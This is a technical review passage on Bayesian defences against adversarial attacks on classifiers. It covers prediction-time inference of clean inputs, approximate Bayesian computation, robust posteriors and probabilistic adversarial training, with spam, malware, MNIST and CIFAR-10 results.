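Naveiro and colleagues built their spam filter, ACRA, on a generative classifier, such as naive Bayes, which models what each category of input looks like. Most classifiers in use model only p(y|x), the probability of each label given the input, and they need protection at least as much. In *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning*, Gallego Alcalá (2021) attacked several filters using the emails that ACRA was tested on. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, was the best filter on clean mail at 94.6% and the worst under attack at 66.3%.

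Gallego and colleagues extend the approach to such classifiers by inferring what the observed input looked like before anyone tampered with it. The defender trains the classifier on clean data in the ordinary way and does not change it afterwards. When an input arrives, the defender works out which clean inputs it might have come from, applies the classifier to each, and averages the predictions.

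### The decision rule

An unprotected classifier takes the probabilities it learned for clean inputs and applies them to x', as if x' = x. The defender needs the label probabilities given that x' is what arrived after possible tampering. Summing over every clean input that might lie behind it gives

$$p(y\mid x')=\sum_x p(y\mid x,x')\,p(x\mid x')$$

Now suppose that once the clean input is known, the altered version adds nothing about the label. Then p(y|x, x') is just p(y|x), which the classifier already supplies, and the defender picks the answer a with the highest expected utility:

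$$a^*(x')=\arg\max_a\sum_y u(a,y)\sum_x p(y\mid x)\,p(x\mid x')$$

For continuous inputs the sum over x becomes an integral. The missing piece is p(x|x'), and Bayes' rule builds it from a model of clean data and the attacker model:

$$p(x\mid x')=\frac{p(x'\mid x)\,p(x)}{\sum_{z}p(x'\mid z)\,p(z)}$$

A clean input gets a large weight only if it is reasonably common and an attacker would likely turn it into x'.

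The spam example from the previous section shows how this works. Half of all clean messages contain the suspicious word, and 90% of those are spam, against 10% of the rest. If 60% of spammers delete the word, 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% of the messages that contain it lose it. When a message arrives without the word, the probability that it used to have it is

$$\frac{0.5\times0.54}{0.5\times0.54+0.5\times1}\approx0.35$$

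The averaged probability of spam is then 0.35 × 0.9 + 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.38. A filter that ignores attackers says 0.10.

The full calculation in the previous section gave 0.42, though, and the difference comes from the assumption that x' adds nothing. Only spammers delete words in this example, so a message that has lost its word is certainly spam, while the rule gives it the 90% that applies to any message with the word. The rule errs the other way on messages that still contain the word. It gives them a 90% chance of being spam when the right figure is 78%, because a spammer would often have deleted it. A defender can avoid both errors by letting the attacker model depend on the label:

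$$p(y\mid x')\;\propto\;\sum_x p(x'\mid x,y)\,p(y\mid x)\,p(x)$$

This is the same quantity that ACRA computes, since p(y|x)p(x) = p(x|y)p(y), but computing it this way does not require a generative classifier. The simpler averaging rule is exact if attackers treat all labels alike, or if the clean input determines the label, as a clearly written digit does.

If the classifier's probabilities, the model of clean data and the attacker model are all correct, no other way of classifying x' has a lower expected loss. This does not guarantee a correct label when the true original has a small weight. The worst-case standard, however, gives no basis for choosing a label when a spam message and a legitimate one could both have become the same x', since any classifier must be wrong about at least one of them. The averaging rule chooses the more probable of the two.

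### Sampling the originals

The example has only two possible originals. In real problems, as with ACRA, the number grows very quickly as the attacker is allowed more changes. Gallego Alcalá points out that with n yes/no features, the number of possible originals is of order n if the attacker changes at most one feature and of order n² if the attacker changes at most two. For a program file described by 76 features, that means 77 possible originals with at most one change and about 1.36 million with up to four. An image has too many possible originals to list. There is also often no formula for p(x'|x), because the attacker model is a simulation that produces altered inputs without computing their probabilities.

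Gallego and colleagues get round both problems with approximate Bayesian computation (ABC), a technique from population genetics for cases where simulating data is easy but calculating its probability is not. Their algorithm, AB-ACRA, goes like this:

1. Draw a clean input x from the model of clean data, for instance by picking a training example at random.
2. Simulate an attack on it, drawing the attacker's aims and beliefs at random as in ACRA.
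3. Compare the result with the observed input x'. If they are close enough, keep x, and otherwise throw it away.
4. Repeat until there are enough kept draws, average the classifier's label probabilities over them, and choose the answer with the highest expected utility.

To see why the kept draws follow p(x|x'), suppose "close enough" means identical. The simulation produces the pair (x, x') with probability p(x)p(x'|x), so discarding the draws that didn't end up as x' leaves each x in proportion to that product. By Bayes' rule, p(x|x') is proportional to the same product. In the spam example, 500 of 1,000 simulated messages start with the word, and 270 of those lose it. The other 500 never had it, so 770 messages match the observed one, and 270 of them, or 35%, originally contained the word.

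A defender who also draws a label for each simulated message, and applies the simulated attack only to spam, can count labels directly. Of the 770 matching messages, 270 are spam that lost the word and 50 are spam that never had it, so the fraction of spam is 320 out of 770, the exact 42%.

The method works with any attacker the defender can simulate and any classifier that outputs probabilities. Some classifiers, such as support vector machines, output a score instead, and Gallego Alcalá notes that the defender must first convert the score into a probability.

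### Tolerance, summaries and the collapse in acceptance

With continuous data such as pixel brightness, a simulated attack will almost never reproduce x' exactly, so the defender has to set a tolerance δ and keep any draw whose attacked version lies within δ of x'.

*Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) gives exact results* (2008) shows that, with a tolerance of δ, the algorithm performs exact inference for a slightly wrong model, one with a uniformly distributed random error added. A defender who uses the algorithm therefore assumes that something shifted the input at random by up to δ after the attacker finished. This is harmless if δ is much smaller than the attacker's change. But if the attacker changes one yes/no feature and the tolerance is also one feature, the added error is as large as the change the defender is trying to undo.

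So δ should be small, but a smaller δ requires more computation. Barber, Voss and Webster (2013) quantified this trade-off in *The Rate of Convergence for Approximate Bayesian Computation*. Let q be the number of values compared in step 3. As δ shrinks, the bias in the answer falls in proportion to δ², while the computation needed for each kept draw grows in proportion to $\delta^{-q}$. Halving δ cuts the bias to a quarter, but multiplies the computation per kept draw by 4 if two values are compared and by 1,024 if ten are.

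A defender who balances the two as well as possible gets

$$\text{error}\;\propto\;\text{cost}^{-2/(q+4)}$$

whereas ordinary sampling, with no tolerance, gets $\text{cost}^{-1/2}$ whatever the dimension. To halve the error, ordinary sampling needs 4 times the computation. By this formula ABC needs 128 times as much for ten values, and about a trillion times as much for 76. These are limiting rates for smooth, continuous data. Barber and colleagues warn against using them to compare problems of different dimension, because the constants differ too, and they cite a suggestion that ABC can work in practice with more values than the theory implies.

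The same collapse occurs with yes/no features. If the features were independent coin flips, one draw in 1,024 would match an observed input with ten features. With 76 features, about one in $10^{23}$ would match, and allowing two mismatches would raise that only to about one in $10^{19}$. Real files are much more alike than sequences of coin flips, so the true match rate is higher, but it still falls as features are added.

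The standard remedy is to compare a few summary statistics of the two inputs, such as the number of suspicious features of each kind, instead of the inputs themselves. This reduces q and raises the acceptance rate again. Ideally the summary would be "sufficient", meaning that it keeps everything the full input reveals about the unknown. *Summary Statistics in Approximate Bayesian Computation* (2015) shows that sufficient summaries with few dimensions are typically unavailable. Any other summary adds an error that remains however small the tolerance is. This problem looks especially bad here because the unknown is the entire clean input, but the defender only needs to keep enough information about that input to predict the label.

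Some models avoid the problem because their probabilities split into separate factors, as they can for time series, so each stage can have its own small summary. The probabilities don't split this way when the attacker compares all the features and changes the most useful one.

The choice of summary also affects security. The verdict depends on x' only through the summary, so an attacker gains nothing by altering a feature the summary leaves out, but the defender loses any evidence it carried. Leaving out every feature that is easy to alter would be much like the worst-case policy of ignoring the suspicious word in the spam example.

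### The malware experiment

The 2020 preprint of this work, *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks. A Bayesian Approach*, reports a test on the program files with 76 yes/no features. The attacker could change one feature of each file.

| Files and defence | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Clean files, no defence | 68% |
| Attacked files, no defence | 52% |
| Attacked files, all nearby originals equally likely | 52% |
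| Attacked files, attacker modelled | 66% |

(The undefended figures are each a point below those given earlier for the regression classifier.)

In the third row, the defender allows for the input having been altered by averaging over everything close to it, without modelling the attacker. This gained nothing, probably because one changed feature leaves 77 possible originals, so the true one gets a weight of only 1/77. An attacker model gives most of the other 76 little weight, because an attacker who started from one of them would usually have had a better change to make than the one that produces x'. Adding this model recovered 14 of the 16 percentage points lost to the attack, and all of that gain came from information about the attacker.

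However, the defender had very good information about the attacker, with beliefs centred on the attacker's true values, much as in the spam tests of ACRA. The 66% was therefore obtained with a nearly correct attacker model, and a defender can't infer from it how well the method would do with a wrong one. The attack was also milder than the four-feature version described earlier, because it changed only one feature.

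Outside an experiment, the defender would have to find those values. *SHERLOC* (2026) proposes inferring them from past attacks by looking for hypotheses about the attacker that fit the observed behaviour. It demonstrates this on linear and polynomial models, then uses the inferred attacker to build a defence. This could help against an attacker who keeps the same aims and methods, but only after the defender has noticed some attacks.

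### Adding uncertainty about the parameters

The method so far takes the classifier's probabilities p(y|x) as given. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, also treat the parameters as uncertain and extend the method from classification to predicting numbers. They use θ for the parameters that determine labels and φ for those that describe clean inputs. The attacker model becomes p(x'|x, θ), because an attacker with access to the system will fit the alteration to θ.

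The defender now has to average over the original input and both sets of parameters:

$$p(y\mid x',D)=\iiint p(y\mid x,\theta)\;p(x\mid x',\theta,\phi)\;p(\theta,\phi\mid x',D)\;dx\,d\theta\,d\phi$$

The last factor is the posterior after seeing both the training data D and the new input x', so in principle the defender has to update the parameters for every input that arrives.

**The offline rule** avoids this by assuming that one input reveals almost nothing about the parameters. The defender replaces p(θ, φ|x', D) with p(θ, φ|D), which can be learned once before deployment, and is left with one average inside another:

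$$p(y\mid x',D)\approx\mathbb{E}_{\theta,\phi\mid D}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{x\mid x',\theta,\phi}\big[p(y\mid x,\theta)\big]\Big]$$

The inner average again needs a model of clean inputs. Arce and colleagues use the N training inputs themselves, each equally likely, and draw S networks $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_S$ from the posterior. Bayes' rule then turns the inner average into a weighted sum:

$$p_{\text{off}}(y\mid x')=\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_{si}\,p(y\mid x_i,\theta_s),\qquad w_{si}=\frac{p(x'\mid x_i,\theta_s)}{\sum_{k}p(x'\mid x_k,\theta_s)}$$

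Each network treats every training input as a candidate original, weighted by how likely an attacker would be to turn it into x'. The networks' answers then count equally.

**The online rule** keeps the information that x' carries about the parameters. By the definition of conditional probability, p(y|x', D) is p(y, x'|D) divided by p(x'|D). Writing each of these as an average over parameters and clean inputs gives

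$$p(y\mid x',D)=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\theta,\phi\mid D}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\mid\phi}\big[p(y\mid x,\theta)\,p(x'\mid x,\theta)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\theta,\phi\mid D}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\mid\phi}\big[p(x'\mid x,\theta)\big]}$$

Replacing both averages with the same S networks and N training inputs, and writing $L_s=\sum_i p(x'\mid x_i,\theta_s)$ for how well network s explains the observed input, this becomes

$$p_{\text{on}}(y\mid x')=\sum_{s=1}^{S}\frac{L_s}{\sum_{r}L_r}\;\underbrace{\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_{si}\,p(y\mid x_i,\theta_s)}_{\text{network }s\text{'s answer}}$$

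The online rule combines the same network predictions as the offline rule but weights them differently. Suppose one network gives a 90% chance that a file is malicious and another gives 20%, and the first explains x' nine times as well. The offline rule averages the two predictions to get 55%, while the online rule gives 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 83%.

The reweighting assumes that the attack carries information about the right parameters. If the attacker model ignores θ, every $L_s$ is the same and the two formulas agree. A dependence on θ is natural when the attacker targets one network, but the formula treats θ as the true parameters, which the defender doesn't know. A white-box attacker knows the defender's collection of sampled networks and would presumably attack their average. Such an attack depends on the training data but gives no further information about which network is right, so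 the online rule would wrongly treat x' as additional evidence about θ.

Both rules keep the whole range of possible originals. Arce and colleagues contrast this with most "purification" defences, which replace x' with a single restored input and classify that. In the spam example, the most probable original is the message as it arrived, so a defence that restored only that one would again give it a 10% chance of being spam. Arce and colleagues also prove that randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input, is a special case of their prediction-time rule.

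### Memory, likelihoods and time

Both formulas need the training inputs for every prediction. Keeping a large dataset available takes a lot of memory, and may be impossible if the data are confidential. The amount of computation also grows with S × N, since the defender must compute how likely each training input was to become x' under each network. With five networks and the 60,000 training digits of MNIST, that is 300,000 evaluations of the attacker model for one image.

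Arce and colleagues cut this to 500 by using 100 randomly chosen training inputs. Even so, classifying one digit with the online rule took 2,470 milliseconds on a powerful graphics processor, compared with 1.6 milliseconds for an undefended Bayesian network. On tables of wine measurements, which have far fewer values per input, classification took only about five times as long as usual.

The shortcut also affects the answer. A new handwritten digit is unlikely to be a small alteration of any of the 100 stored images, so the true original is almost certainly missing from the list. The weights mostly depend on which stored images look somewhat similar and on how much random noise the attacker model allows. Both rules lowered accuracy on clean digits, which Arce and colleagues attribute to too much smoothing.

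A more basic obstacle is evaluating the likelihood p(x'|x, θ). This is easy if the attacker model is a fixed attack followed by Gaussian noise, because the defender can run the attack on x and measure how far the result is from x'. But many realistic attacks take repeated steps and involve random starting points or unknown settings, and no formula gives the probability that such an attack ends at x'. The defender can only simulate the attack, and so must return to ABC, which Arce and colleagues say scales poorly with the number of features.

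They consider neural methods of simulation-based inference more promising, but did not test any. These methods train a network on simulated pairs of clean and attacked inputs, so the defender doesn't have to wait for matches to turn up by chance. For large problems, they move the reasoning about attackers into training, as do Gallego and colleagues, so that classifying a new input takes no longer than usual.

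## Training against a probability distribution of attacks

Inferring the original of every input at prediction time is slow. The alternative is to simulate attacks during training and learn parameters that are robust to them. Simulating attacks is also easier than inferring originals because, as Gallego and colleagues point out, generating an attacked input x' from the original x only requires a model of the attacker, whereas recovering x from x' requires inverting that model.

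### The robust posterior

The ordinary likelihood p(y|x, θ) scores parameters by the probability they give to the correct label of a clean training input. Arce and colleagues replace it with the average probability over the attacks the defender expects on that input:

$$\int p(y_i\mid x',\theta)\,p(x'\mid x_i,\theta)\,dx'$$

The attacker model again depends on θ. Bayes' rule then gives the robust posterior:

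$$p_{\text{rob}}(\theta\mid D)\;\propto\;p(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{N}\int p(y_i\mid x',\theta)\,p(x'\mid x_i,\theta)\,dx'$$

The posterior gives more weight to networks that still label the training inputs correctly after simulated attacks. To classify an input x', the defender averages the predictions of networks drawn from this posterior, as with any Bayesian neural network. This step needs neither the training data nor a model of clean inputs.

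Arce and colleagues prove that the training-time and prediction-time defences generally give different predictions. Their example is a model y = θx plus noise, with an attacker who rescales x and adds further noise. Suppose the defender observes x' = 0. In the training-time defence, θx' is zero for every θ, so the only uncertainty about y comes from the label noise. The prediction-time defence's predictions are less certain because the original x may not have been zero. Training on attacks does not explicitly account for this uncertainty about the original input.

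### A bound that can be computed

The robust posterior has no closed form, so Arce and colleagues approximate it by variational inference. They choose a simple distribution $q_\psi(\theta)$ and adjust its settings ψ to maximise

$$\mathcal{L}(\psi)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim q_\psi}\Big[\sum_i\log\mathbb{E}_{x'\mid x_i,\theta}\big[p(y_i\mid x',\theta)\big]\Big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q_\psi\,\|\,p(\theta)\big)$$

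The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $q_\psi$ is from the prior. If $q_\psi$ could take any form, the robust posterior would maximise the objective.

The logarithm of an average causes trouble, because estimating it from a few sampled attacks gives a biased answer. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average. Swapping the two therefore gives a lower bound on the objective:

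$$\tilde{\mathcal{L}}(\psi)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim q_\psi}\Big[\sum_i\mathbb{E}_{x'\mid x_i,\theta}\big[\log p(y_i\mid x',\theta)\big]\Big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q_\psi\,\|\,p(\theta)\big)\;\le\;\mathcal{L}(\psi)$$

Each training step is now simple:

1. Draw a network θ from $q_\psi$.
2. For each training input in the batch, draw an attack on that network.
3. Compute the log-probability of the correct label on the attacked input, and subtract the divergence from the prior.
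4. Adjust ψ to raise the result.

The swap also changes how much successful attacks count in training. Suppose a network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 under half of the attacks and 0.01 under the other half. The exact objective is the logarithm of the average probability, which is −0.79. The bound is the average logarithm, which is −2.36, a much worse score. The gradient of the exact objective weights each sampled attack in proportion to the probability of the correct label under it, so the successful attacks get about 1% of the weight. The gradient of the bound weights all the attacks equally. Training on the exact likelihood could therefore do little to correct the network's errors under successful attacks, so the approximation is arguably the better objective for security.

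### Adversarial training as a limiting case

Ordinary adversarial training falls out of the robust posterior in a few lines. Define the loss as L(θ, x, y) = −log p(y|x, θ) and take logarithms:

$$\log p_{\text{rob}}(\theta\mid D)=\log p(\theta)+\sum_i\log\mathbb{E}_{x'\mid x_i,\theta}\big[p(y_i\mid x',\theta)\big]+\text{const.}$$

Suppose the defender is certain that the attacker will make the most damaging permitted change. The attacker model then puts all its probability on one input, and the average disappears:

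$$\log p_{\text{rob}}(\theta\mid D)=\log p(\theta)-\sum_i\max_{x'\in A_\varepsilon(x_i)}L(\theta,x',y_i)+\text{const.}$$

Now keep only the most probable θ, and give every θ the same prior probability:

$$\theta^*=\arg\min_\theta\sum_i\max_{x'\in A_\varepsilon(x_i)}L(\theta,x',y_i)$$

This is the min-max problem of Mądry and colleagues, applied to the training set. A normal prior on the weights, centred on zero, would add a penalty on large weights.

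So adversarial training leaves out uncertainty about both the attack and the parameters. The derivation doesn't show that restoring either improves security, and a defender can restore one without the other. *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) keeps the worst attack but restores the distribution over parameters. It uses a Gibbs posterior, which weights parameters by exp(−loss) for a loss the designer chooses, here the worst-case loss. In linear regression, if the attacker can move x by a Euclidean distance of at most ε, the worst attack raises the squared error from $(y-\theta^\top x)^2$ to $(|y-\theta^\top x|+\varepsilon\lVert\theta\rVert)^2$, so training needs no search for attacks. The paper also derives guarantees for performance on new data. Restoring uncertainty about the attack means no longer minimising the worst-case loss, because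 the average loss can be low while the maximum is high.

### Which attacks to train on

The choice of p(x'|x, θ) now matters a great deal. Arce and colleagues try three versions.

**A noisy single-step attack** moves the input a distance ε along the gradient of the loss and then adds Gaussian noise η:

$$x'=x+\varepsilon\,\frac{\nabla_xL(\theta,x,y)}{\lVert\nabla_xL(\theta,x,y)\rVert_2}+\eta$$

A mixture distribution adds only Gaussian noise with probability 0.4 and makes each of three single-step attacks with probability 0.2. The first attack raises the ordinary loss, the second uses a loss devised by Carlini and Wagner, and the third is meant to make the network uncertain. The step length is fixed at 1.

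**A learned attacker** is a second neural network that takes an image and its correct label and outputs a mean and a spread for the change to each pixel. In each round, the attacker network trains to raise the classifier's loss, and then the classifier trains on attacks sampled from the attacker's output distribution. The defender doesn't have to specify an attack method in advance.

An earlier scheme applied ARA to training. Gallego and colleagues simulate attacks with many noisy steps:

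$$x_{t+1}=x_t-\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x\log p(y\mid x_t,\theta)+\xi_t,\qquad\xi_t\sim\mathcal{N}(0,2\epsilon)$$

Here ϵ is the step size. Without the noise ξ, this would be FGSM repeated many times. The noise turns it into a version of Langevin dynamics, which draws samples by following a gradient and adding noise at each step. With small steps and the plain gradient instead of its sign, it would visit points in proportion to exp(loss), so it favours damaging alterations without always choosing the most damaging one. Gallego and colleagues also draw the step size and the number of steps at random, because the defender doesn't know how aggressive or persistent the attacker will be.

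The attacker doesn't know the exact network either. The defender trains several networks in parallel, adding noise to each parameter update so that the networks together approximate a posterior distribution. The defender also simulates attacks on each network.

*How to beat a Bayesian adversary* (2024) uses similar noisy steps but projects the alteration back inside the permitted radius after each one. The defender can also scale the noise. As the noise shrinks to zero, the attack becomes ordinary projected gradient ascent, so the defender can move gradually from random attacks towards the worst case by reducing it.

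Gallego Alcalá tested ARA training on spam with a logistic regression and a small neural network, using equal amounts of clean and attacked data. The two models correctly classified 93.1% and 93.7% of clean mail before the defence, and 94.6% and 96.0% of *attacked* mail after it. Gallego Alcalá suggests that the adversary's presence regularises the model, discouraging it from fitting quirks of the training data. Another possibility is that a classifier trained on disguised spam learns to recognise the disguise. The simulated attacks change whole words, so the noisy gradient steps don't apply and the test covers only the attacker's uncertainty about the model.

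On MNIST, with a network of 50 hidden units, ARA training gave higher accuracy than adversarial training under both FGSM and PGD, and the gap widened as the attacks grew stronger, though the accuracies appear only in graphs. Gallego and colleagues also report that, after ARA training, the network's implicit probability model assigned clean and attacked digits similar log-probabilities, with an average difference of 0.07, compared with 1.76 after adversarial training. But their training loss penalised this difference, so the low figure shows that the penalty worked and is weak evidence of robustness.

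### The 2025 MNIST experiment

Arce and colleagues tested their defences on MNIST with a small BNN, limiting attackers to an L2 (Euclidean) distance of 2. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an attacker could turn four black pixels white or shift all 784 pixels by about 0.07. For comparison, *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) trains and tests at a radius of 1.5, and uses a radius of 4 for changes large enough to alter which digit an image shows.

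The table gives accuracy on clean digits, under a single-step attack, and under 50-step PGD. Log loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability given to the correct digit, so lower is better. A classifier that gave every digit a probability of 10% would score 2.30.

| Defence | Clean | One step | PGD | Log loss, clean | Log loss, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 32% | 6% | 0.12 | 16.33 |
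| Adversarial training (one-step) | 87% | 44% | 14% | 2.82 | 14.90 |
| Noisy one-step, attacks only | 84% | 72% | 58% | 2.90 | 5.62 |
| Noisy one-step, half clean | 96% | 81% | 67% | 0.37 | 3.56 |
| Mixture | 97% | 86% | 70% | 0.22 | 2.88 |
| Learned attacker, half clean | 96% | 81% | 60% | 0.38 | 4.64 |
| Offline prediction-time rule | 87% | 80% | 77% | 10.18 | 10.71 |
| Online prediction-time rule | 89% | 83% | 81% | 3.46 | 4.10 |

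Without clean data in training, the classifier trained against the learned attacker got only 59% of clean digits right. The mixture did best among the training-time defences, even though it trained with steps of length 1 and faced attacks up to twice as long. It roughly doubled the time per training batch, from 2.5 to 4.7 milliseconds, but did not slow prediction.

The log losses are less encouraging. Under PGD, every defence scored worse than assigning each digit a probability of 10%. The online rule did so even on clean digits, with an average log loss of 3.46. It classified 89% of them correctly, so its errors must have been extremely confident. At this radius, the probabilities would be seriously misleading for a defender choosing answers by expected utility.

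Arce and colleagues also tested whether uncertainty could still flag unfamiliar inputs under attack. They mixed digits with pictures of clothing, then altered the clothing to make the network confident and the digits to make it wrong and uncertain. They discarded the half of the inputs with the most uncertain predictions and measured accuracy on the rest. The mixture and the learned attacker gave the highest accuracy at every attack strength.

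The same defences work for predicting numbers, though less reliably. On wine-quality scores, PGD raised the root mean square error of an undefended network from 0.75 to 15.19. Under the same attack, the error was 6.46 with adversarial training and 1.09 with the mixture. On Californian house prices, however, the mixture did worse than no defence under PGD, with an error of 0.52 compared with 0.43. It did better only under an attack that also targeted the network's uncertainty.

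### Weak baseline, uncertain attack

Both networks trained on a mix of clean and one-step attacked digits, and the main difference between them was the added noise. The jump from 14% to 67% therefore seems to be strong evidence for modelling the attack as random, at least when compared with one-step training. Arce and colleagues did not include the standard method of Mądry and colleagues, which uses many-step attacks in training.

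One-step training can fail completely against PGD. In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) trained the same network on each kind of attack separately, using the CIFAR-10 photographs. After training on FGSM, it classified 87% of clean images correctly but only 0.01% under 20-step PGD. After training on ten-step PGD, it classified 46% correctly under the same 20-step attack. A network can learn to resist the one alteration that a single step produces while remaining vulnerable to others nearby. Random noise may help only because it stops the network from fitting that one alteration, in which case it would repair one-step training but not improve on many-step training.

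The baseline seems to have had other problems too. It lost nine percentage points of clean accuracy even though half its training data was clean. On the house-price data, its error under PGD was 1.69, about four times that of the undefended network.

In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) trained an MNIST network on many-step attacks measured by three distances, one of them L2. Its accuracy was 52% when the attacker could choose the worst of the three for each digit and use methods that don't rely on gradients, so its accuracy against L2 attacks alone must be at least 52%. The network and the attacks differ from those of Arce and colleagues, so this is only a rough guide, but 52% is far above 14%. Tramèr and Boneh also found that training against several kinds of attack gives less protection from each than training against that kind alone.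 A proper many-step baseline for L2 might therefore close most of the gap to the noisy version and the mixture.

Tramèr and Boneh found that some of their networks withstood gradient-based attacks only because training had made the gradients useless to the attacker. Attacks that did not use gradients succeeded. All the attacks in the 2025 experiment use gradients, so the higher figures of 67% and 70% are upper limits on accuracy under the worst permitted attack, and the true values could be much lower.

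The online rule's 81% is even harder to interpret. An adaptive attack on it would have to follow the gradient through the whole rule, including the weights it places on stored training images. At 2.47 seconds per prediction, 50 steps of such an attack would take at least two minutes per digit. Arce and colleagues call their attacks white-box but don't say whether the attacks followed this full gradient.

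On the wine data, the online rule's error was 1.11 without an attack and between 1.07 and 1.11 under the four attacks. An attacker who knew the rule and searched well would normally raise the error, and should almost never lower it. Either the attacks were aimed at something else, or the rule smooths its predictions so heavily that the input makes little difference. The undefended network's clean error was only 0.75, compared with 1.11 for the online rule, which suggests that smoothing is at least partly responsible. Until someone tests the online rule against an attack designed for it, its 81% isn't good evidence that it is more secure than the mixture.

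### Ye and Zhu's inconsistent conditionals

A Bayesian training method from 2018 had a similar aim. Ye and Zhu (2018), in *Bayesian Adversarial Learning*, object that adversarial training prepares for a single worst case within preset limits, so robustness may deteriorate sharply when an attacker goes beyond them. They put probability distributions on both sides of the contest. Let D be the clean training set, $\tilde D$ an attacked version of it, and $c(\tilde D,D)$ the cost of the alterations, with α setting how much that cost matters. The learner and the adversary then follow

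$$p(\theta\mid\tilde D)\propto e^{-L(\tilde D,\theta)}\,p(\theta),\qquad p(\tilde D\mid\theta,D)\propto e^{+L(\tilde D,\theta)-\alpha c(\tilde D,D)}$$

Ye and Zhu alternate between drawing parameters for the learner, which favours a low loss, and drawing attacked data for the adversary, which favours a high loss. This follows the pattern of Gibbs sampling, a standard way to sample from a joint distribution when only its conditional distributions are easy to sample from.

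Arce and colleagues prove that no joint distribution has these two conditionals. Suppose one did. The learner's formula would require it to have the form

$$p(\theta,\tilde D\mid D)=e^{-L(\tilde D,\theta)}\,p(\theta)\,g(\tilde D,D)$$

where g doesn't involve θ. For a fixed θ, the probability of the attacked data would then be proportional to $e^{-L}g$. The adversary's formula says it is proportional to $e^{+L-\alpha c}$. Both can hold only if

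$$g(\tilde D,D)=k(\theta)\,e^{2L(\tilde D,\theta)-\alpha c(\tilde D,D)}$$

for some factor k that depends only on θ. The left side doesn't depend on θ, but the right side does, which is a contradiction. The one escape would be a loss that splits into a part depending only on the data and a part depending only on the parameters. With such a loss the data would have no bearing on which parameters fit best, so no useful classifier has one.

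The proof undermines the claim that Ye and Zhu's sampler draws from a Bayesian posterior. Its output doesn't come from updating any single probability model, so agreement among 90% of the sampled networks can't be read as a 90% degree of belief. The networks may still be hard to fool. Adversarial training also alternates between attack and defence, and the formulas have opposite signs only because the attacker and defender have opposite aims. Arce and colleagues say explicitly that their criticism doesn't concern the algorithm's practical usefulness.

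The same objection seems to apply to ARA training, which also samples attacks that raise the loss and then parameters that lower it. Gallego Alcalá argues that this procedure samples from a posterior given a mixture of clean and attacked data. In doing so, Gallego Alcalá treats the mixture as a fixed dataset, but the algorithm regenerates the attacked half against the current parameters.

In theory, the robust posterior avoids the problem because the attack distribution is part of the likelihood. But most of the attacks in the experiments use the correct label to decide how to alter the input, so the averaged "probabilities" of the labels need not add up to 1. For example, if the network gives each of two labels 0.5 on a clean input, and an attack lowers whichever one is correct to 0.4, the averages add up to 0.8. In practice, the robust posterior is therefore built from a loss, like the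 Gibbs posterior for linear models, rather than derived from a proper likelihood.

### Probabilistic adversarial training

Zhang and colleagues set out to improve average performance. Their target is random-perturbation robustness, the probability that a verdict stays right when a perturbation is drawn at random, here from a Gaussian around the clean image. (They call it probabilistic robustness, which for BNNs usually means something else.)

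They obtain a lower bound from the average loss. A misclassified image has a probability of at most 1/2 on the correct label, so its loss is at least log 2, or about 0.69. If the average loss under random noise is 0.1, at most 0.1/0.69, or 14%, of perturbations can cause an error. In general,

$$\text{random-perturbation robustness}\;\ge\;1-\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{noise}}[L]}{\log 2}$$

Zhang and colleagues write their bound in terms of the divergence between the noise distribution and a distribution concentrated where the loss is high. The extra terms cancel, so the bound reduces to the average loss divided by the smallest loss of any misclassified image. That smallest loss is at least log 2.

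The obvious way to improve the bound is to train on random noise, with no attacker at all. Zhang and colleagues take a longer route and sample alterations that are both close to the image and damaging:

$$p_{\text{adv}}(x')\;\propto\;e^{-c_1\lVert x'-x\rVert^2}\,e^{c_2L(\theta,x',y)}$$

The method then weights each sample by $e^{-c_2L}$, which exactly undoes the preference for damaging alterations. As the number of samples per image grows, the weighted gradient provably converges to the gradient from plain Gaussian noise.

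The version they run is different. It draws one alteration per image and weights it by $e^{-\beta L}$, with β = 0.001 in place of $c_2$ = 0.42. If the sampling were exact, training would then lower the following quantity for each image, with λ = $c_2$ − β:

$$R_\lambda=\frac1\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_{\text{noise}}\big[e^{\lambda L}\big]$$

$R_\lambda$ approaches the average loss as λ approaches zero and the maximum loss as λ grows. Suppose 1% of perturbations cause a loss of 10 and the rest cause none. The average is 0.1, the maximum is 10, and $R_\lambda$ at λ = 0.42 is about 1.2. Training on $R_\lambda$ would therefore be a compromise between minimizing the average loss and minimizing the maximum.

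The sampling is far from exact, though. Langevin dynamics with the method's step size of 0.3 requires noise with a standard deviation of about 0.77 at each step, but the method uses 0.001. That makes the sampler nearly a deterministic search for the best trade-off between damage and distance. The weights also have little effect, since an alteration with a loss of 10 gets 99% of the weight of one with no loss. In practice, the method is close to many-step adversarial training with a penalty on distance instead of a fixed radius.

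The results are for one network on CIFAR-10. PGD could change each pixel by up to 8/255, and the noise column uses the largest of four noise levels. MART is a variant of adversarial training that gives extra weight to misclassified images.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Robustness to random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8% | 0.0% | 16.4% |
| FGSM | 87.2% | 0.0% | 59.9% |
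| PGD | 82.0% | 45.8% | 77.0% |
| MART | 78.6% | 51.3% | 78.3% |
| Probabilistic adversarial training | 82.4% | 32.5% | 80.6% |

(At lower noise levels the last column exceeds clean accuracy for some networks, so it presumably leaves out images that the network gets wrong without noise.)

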